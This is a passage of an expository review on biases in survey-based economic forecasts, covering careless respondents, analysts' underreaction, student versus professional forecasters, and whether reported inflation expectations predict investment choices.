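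By the same arithmetic, if the share of careless respondents doubles from 5% to 10% between two rounds of a survey, as could easily happen when a panel's quality declines, the public will seem to expect 2.4 points more inflation. Differences in how carefully women and men answer could also contribute to the gap between their inflation forecasts, which may have narrowed when respondents could earn a bonus.

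Carelessness can also create a correlation between two answers. Zorowitz and colleagues warn that when some people hurry through both a symptom questionnaire and a psychological task, symptoms can appear to be linked to poor performance. The same can happen in forecasting surveys. Suppose that perceived past inflation and expected inflation are unrelated among careful people, who answer 3% on average to both questions, and that a tenth of respondents type random numbers for both. The correlation across the whole sample is then about 0.7, because the careless respondents tend to give higher numbers on both questions. Some of the link between perceived and expected inflation in Drobot and colleagues' survey may therefore come from careless answers rather than from people projecting the past into the future.

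Careless respondents can also share a habit that biases their answers in one direction. Sarna, Dar and Mazor (2026), in *Biased and inattentive responding contribute to apparent metacognitive biases in mental health*, re-examined large online studies that had linked psychiatric traits to over- or underconfidence. They concluded that how people fill in questionnaires may largely explain these links. An earlier version, *Biased and Inattentive Responding Drive Apparent Metacognitive Biases in Mental Health*, reports that inattentive people were systematically overconfident. In a density forecast, the quickest way to reach the required total is to put all 100 points in one range. If hurried respondents did this, a group with more of them would seem more certain about inflation, and a larger sample or a median would not necessarily correct the bias.

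Researchers can check whether some groups answer more carefully than others by asking all respondents about a number they have just read, such as the official inflation rate on the previous page. If the groups differ about as much on that question as in their forecasts, the forecast gap probably comes from how carefully they answered.

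## Do the measured biases carry over to experts and real decisions?

Even after researchers rule out careless answers, a bias they measure in an online survey may exist only in such surveys. Most respondents are amateurs who spend a few minutes on the task and lose a few cents if they are wrong. Researchers can test a result's external validity, or how far it holds for other people, tasks and settings, by examining professionals' forecasts, giving experts and amateurs the same task, or checking whether people act on the forecasts they report.

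### Economists and stock analysts

Afrouzi and colleagues regressed forecast errors on revisions and found that the coefficient *b* was more negative for less persistent series, for both professional economists and MTurk workers. Noise alone could produce this pattern in both groups, so the similarity is weak evidence that they share a bias.

Stock analysts' forecasts of company sales are more informative. The researchers estimated *b* separately for each company and grouped the companies by how persistent their sales were. The coefficient was again lower where sales were less persistent, but it was positive for most companies, meaning that analysts revised their forecasts too little. Yearly forecasts and earnings forecasts gave very similar results.

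Suppose an analyst expects sales of $100 million, and news justifies a forecast of $110 million. If the analyst raises the forecast only to $108 million, sales will exceed it by $2 million on average. That is a quarter of the $8 million revision, so *b* is 0.25. Random errors in the forecasts can't explain a positive *b*, because they push it towards −0.5. If the forecasts contain such errors, the analysts underreact even more than the regression suggests.

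The MTurk workers did not clearly underreact to any of their series. Analysts may underreact because they absorb news slowly, or because reversing a large revision would make them look foolish. In the second case, their published forecasts would differ from what they believe. In the appendix to their 2023 paper, Afrouzi and colleagues extend their theory to include underreaction. The extended theory can fit both groups, but to predict the bias in a new setting, a researcher would have to know in advance whether overreaction or underreaction will be stronger.

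### Paid students and unpaid professionals

The way people learn from their errors also seems to differ between the laboratory and professional work. Pei (2025), in *Minimizing Errors or Surprises?*, pooled 18 "learning-to-forecast" experiments in which 801 participants, mainly students, made 41,490 forecasts. They predicted a market price that depended on their group's average forecast, typically about 50 times in two hours, and earned more for smaller errors. Pei describes their forecasts with a simple rule:

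new forecast = last forecast + G × (last price − last forecast)

If a student forecast 50, the price was 60 and G is 0.5, the student corrects for half the error and next forecasts 55. When prices keep coming in above the forecasts, G is too low and the student should raise it. When the errors keep changing sign, G is too high. Pei tested whether students adjusted G after errors of any size or mainly after large ones, since adjusting mainly after large errors takes less effort. Both versions of the test favoured adjusting mainly after large errors in 15 of the 18 experiments, and one version did in the other three.

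Pei then applied the tests to professional forecasts of 21 US economic series between 1980 and 2024. The forecasts fit the students' habit in only two series. In seven, the professionals corrected G about equally often whatever the size of the error. In ten, they did the opposite of the students, for example by adjusting more after small errors.

The students had money at stake and the professionals did not, so Pei concludes that ability matters more than motivation. That is a reasonable guess, but the groups also differed in other ways. The professionals knew the subject, had computers and did not have to produce 50 forecasts in two hours. They also supplied far less data, averaging three to six usable forecasts per person for each series, compared with about 48 per student.

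Random slips may also explain part of the students' apparent habit. Suppose the student in the example always uses a G of 0.5 but types 62 instead of 55 by mistake. Measured G is then 12/10 = 1.2. If the next price is 58, the error is −4, and the student's rule gives a new forecast of 60. Measured G has fallen to 0.5 just after the errors changed sign, as if the student had learned from them. Bigger slips cause bigger errors, so these false corrections would be most common after large errors.

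A payment rule can fail to reward accuracy when forecasts are poor. In one of the pooled studies, the payment fell to zero at an error of seven points, but the average error in the four experiments ranged from about 14 to 27 points. A student who was 20 points off gained nothing by halving the error. Pei finds that students in this study responded the least to large errors and suggests that the weak penalty was the reason.

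### Experts and amateurs on the same task

DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, avoided many of these differences by giving every forecaster the same questions. In May 2015, they had 9,861 MTurk workers press two keys alternately for ten minutes, earning a point for each pair of presses. Each worker read one of 18 messages about pay or another motive. The forecasters learned the average scores for three of the messages: 1,521 points with no bonus, 2,029 with a bonus of one cent per 100 points, and 2,175 with ten cents per 100 points. They predicted the averages for the other 15, which included offers of charity donations, offers of delayed bonuses and a plea to try hard.

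The forecasters were 208 academics in economics and psychology, 465 students and 762 other MTurk workers. Five randomly chosen academics would each receive $1,000 minus 1/200 of their mean squared error. An academic with the group's average squared error would receive about $751. This formula rewards reporting the mean and, unlike a contest, doesn't encourage extreme forecasts. Students had the same kind of incentive. Most MTurk forecasters had a small chance of a similar prize of up to $100.

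In the table, errors are in points. The rank correlation measures how well forecasts put the 15 messages in order, where 1 means a perfect order and 0 means no relationship.

| Forecasters | Average individual error | Error of the group's average forecast | Average individual rank correlation | Rank correlation of the group's average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 169 | 93 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
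| PhD students | 168 | 92 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Undergraduates | 188 | 88 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| MBA students | 198 | 101 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| MTurk workers | 272 | 147 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

The MTurk workers' forecasts were off by 272 points on average, more than the 224 points expected from random guesses between 1,500 and 2,200. But individual workers were as good as individual academics at putting their forecasts in the right order, and as a group the workers were better.

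Both results are possible because many workers forecast too low on every question. A person who predicts 1,700, 1,800 and 1,900 when the true scores are 1,900, 2,000 and 2,100 gets the order right but is 200 points too low each time. A quarter of the MTurk workers were at least 200 points too low on average. DellaVigna and Pope suspect that the answer sliders contributed, because they started towards the left. If they are right, part of this bias came from the answer format rather than from what the workers believed. The academics used the same sliders and almost none of them were that far off, so the format can't be the whole explanation.

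Averaging forecasts improved accuracy in every group. The average forecast of five academics was off by 114 points, and that of twenty was off by 99. But averaging did not remove errors that most of the academics shared. When workers could earn only one cent per 1,000 points, the academics predicted an average score of 1,657, but the actual average was 1,883. They had underestimated how much effort a token payment can produce, and people may make the same mistake when judging the small bonuses in online surveys.

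Full professors were no more accurate than assistant professors, and academics who had published on the subject of a message predicted its effect no better than others. Accuracy on one question was a much better guide than rank or publications to accuracy on the rest. DellaVigna and Pope used this and other information, such as confidence and time spent, to identify the most promising fifth of the MTurk workers. Average forecasts from groups of 20 of these workers were off by 81 points, compared with 101 for groups of 20 academics. Researchers who want accurate forecasts should consider selecting people this way, but they shouldn't do so to measure what the public expects, because the selection removes the people whose beliefs are furthest from the truth.

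DellaVigna and Pope also promised 258 of the MTurk workers an individual bonus of up to $5 and made the reward for accuracy more prominent. These changes had no effect on accuracy. The bonus formula may partly explain why. It deducted $1 for every 20,000 points of mean squared error, so the bonus reached zero at 100,000. Mean squared error averaged about 129,000 across all MTurk workers, so many of the least accurate had little or nothing to gain from a modest improvement.

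These results come from a task that was new to everyone. DellaVigna and Pope note that experts may have a larger advantage when institutional details matter, as they do for inflation, or when they can spend days on a forecast instead of about twenty minutes.

### Do people act on the forecasts they report?

A bias in household forecasts matters most to a central bank if it affects what people do with their money. Armantier, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2015) tested this link directly in *Inflation Expectations and Behavior*. They surveyed 771 Americans in the summer of 2010 and 734 of them again about five months later. Respondents received $20 per survey, with no bonus for an accurate forecast. They were older, richer and better educated than the US population.

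After giving their inflation forecast and answering more than 30 other questions, respondents made ten choices between two investments. Investment A paid $550 minus $50 for each percentage point of inflation over the next year. Investment B paid a fixed amount, which ranged from $100 to $550 across the ten choices. Someone who expects 5% inflation should value A at about $300, so they should choose A when B pays $250 and choose B when it pays $350. Someone who expects higher inflation should switch to B at a lower amount. A year after each survey, two randomly chosen respondents received the payoff from one of their choices, up to $600.

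In the first survey, 87% of those who answered all the relevant questions switched at most once and in the right direction, as did 91% in the second. Their choices matched their forecasts fairly well on average. People who always took the fixed payment had forecast average inflation of 9.3% in the first survey and 10.2% in the second, compared with 4.1% and 4.8% for everyone. The relationship held after adjusting for age, income and education. It was also about as strong when the forecast question was about "the prices of the things I usually spend money on", even though the investment depended on official inflation.

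Individuals' choices matched their forecasts less closely. In the first survey, only 32% made the choices that a person indifferent to risk would make given the same forecast, while 41% were more cautious and 27% more adventurous. Some of this variation reflects real differences in attitudes to risk, because people who described themselves as willing to take risks stayed with A for longer. But some attitude to risk can explain almost any single set of choices, so the repeated survey is a better test. Among the 502 people who made consistent choices both times, those who changed their forecasts tended to change their investments accordingly. Only 6% appeared cautious in one survey and adventurous in the other.

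The link between people's forecasts and their investment choices was weaker for those with less education and those who did worse on six questions about numbers and finance. People were about 6% more likely to choose consistently in both surveys for each additional question they answered correctly. Among people who chose consistently, those with less education or lower scores still made choices further from what their forecasts implied. They may have misunderstood the investments, or their forecasts may not have reflected what they believed.

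People who skipped questions or chose inconsistently also gave higher and more variable inflation forecasts. Some of the upward bias in an average forecast may therefore come from people whose forecasts don't predict their behaviour well. If so, a central bank that uses the average in a model of household spending will overestimate how much the bias affects spending.

Armantier and colleagues describe their experiment as a first step, because they told respondents exactly how inflation would affect the investment, whereas someone choosing a savings account has to notice that inflation matters. The experiment also doesn't show whether an accuracy incentive would strengthen the link between forecasts and choices, because it didn't offer one. The later evidence on spending plans was too imprecise to answer that question.

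### What changes when the decision is real

The most obvious difference between surveys and real decisions is the amount of money involved. The largest bias in the 2017 experiment cost a worker about 19 cents over 40 forecasts, while one extra percentage point of interest on a $300,000 mortgage costs about $3,000 a year. Higher stakes don't necessarily improve reasoning, as the Nairobi experiment showed, but they give people a reason to consult an adviser or postpone the decision, neither of which most surveys allow.

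Researchers can't easily recreate high stakes with a larger bonus. Armantier and colleagues point out that rewards for accuracy are incentive-compatible only if respondents have no other stake in the outcome, and nearly everyone has a stake in inflation. A pensioner on a fixed income who expects 3% inflation but fears 8% could forecast 8%, so as to receive the bonus if inflation is high and the money is needed most. Nobody would do this for $10, but a bonus large enough to resemble a real financial decision could make such insurance attractive.

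Participants in forecasting experiments usually see the outcome and their score after every round, whereas a household may choose a mortgage only a few times and never learn how the alternative would have turned out. Practice can reduce some biases, so these may be larger in rare decisions than in the laboratory. Professionals forecast far more often than households, but Armantier and colleagues cite earlier arguments that professionals may misreport their beliefs for strategic reasons or to protect their reputations. This complicates any comparison between their published forecasts and the private guesses of survey respondents.

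In an experiment, everyone sees the latest value on screen, but in real life people also choose what news to follow. Suppose only half the public notices a piece of inflation news, and those who do raise their forecasts 1.4 times as much as they should. The public's average forecast then rises only 0.7 times as much as it should, so total spending might respond too little even though everyone who noticed the news overreacted.

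Finally, a survey requires a number from everyone, including people who would never use a forecast to make a decision. A borrower who has no idea where interest rates are heading can take a fixed-rate mortgage and not need to predict them. In financial markets, people with no opinion can stay out, and those who trade larger sums have more influence on prices. An average that counts every respondent equally may therefore describe public opinion well but still be a poor guide to prices.

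### The direction of a bias and its size

Some biases have the same direction in different groups but differ in size. The MTurk workers, the MIT students and the students in Osaka all overreacted to series with little or no persistence. For series with no persistence, the implied persistence was 0.45 on MTurk and as high as 0.64 in Osaka, so a researcher can't assume that either figure will hold elsewhere.

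A bias can change size even when the same people answer the same question. In Armantier and colleagues' first survey, respondents forecast 4.1% inflation on average. Actual inflation was 3.8%, and the 0.3-point gap could be due to chance. Five months later, the same respondents forecast 4.8% on average, and inflation was 2.9%, a gap of 1.9 points. Some of the change may be bad luck. A central bank that had subtracted the first gap from the second forecast would have predicted 4.5%, which was still 1.6 points too high.

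Knowing the direction of a bias is enough for some purposes. If a theory predicts no overreaction when a series has no persistence, clear overreaction in such a series is evidence against the theory, whatever its size. An employer choosing among the messages in DellaVigna and Pope's experiment could have relied on the MTurk workers' ranking, although their predicted scores were far too low. But to correct a forecast or estimate how a bias affects the economy, researchers need to know the size of the bias in the setting they care about.

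They also need to check that the bias runs in the same direction there. An investor who knew only the laboratory results might assume that analysts overreact, and might therefore discount the analysts' revisions. In the earlier example, the analyst raised a sales forecast from $100 million to $108 million when the news justified $110 million. Discounting that revision by a quarter would give $106 million and double the error from $2 million to $4 million.
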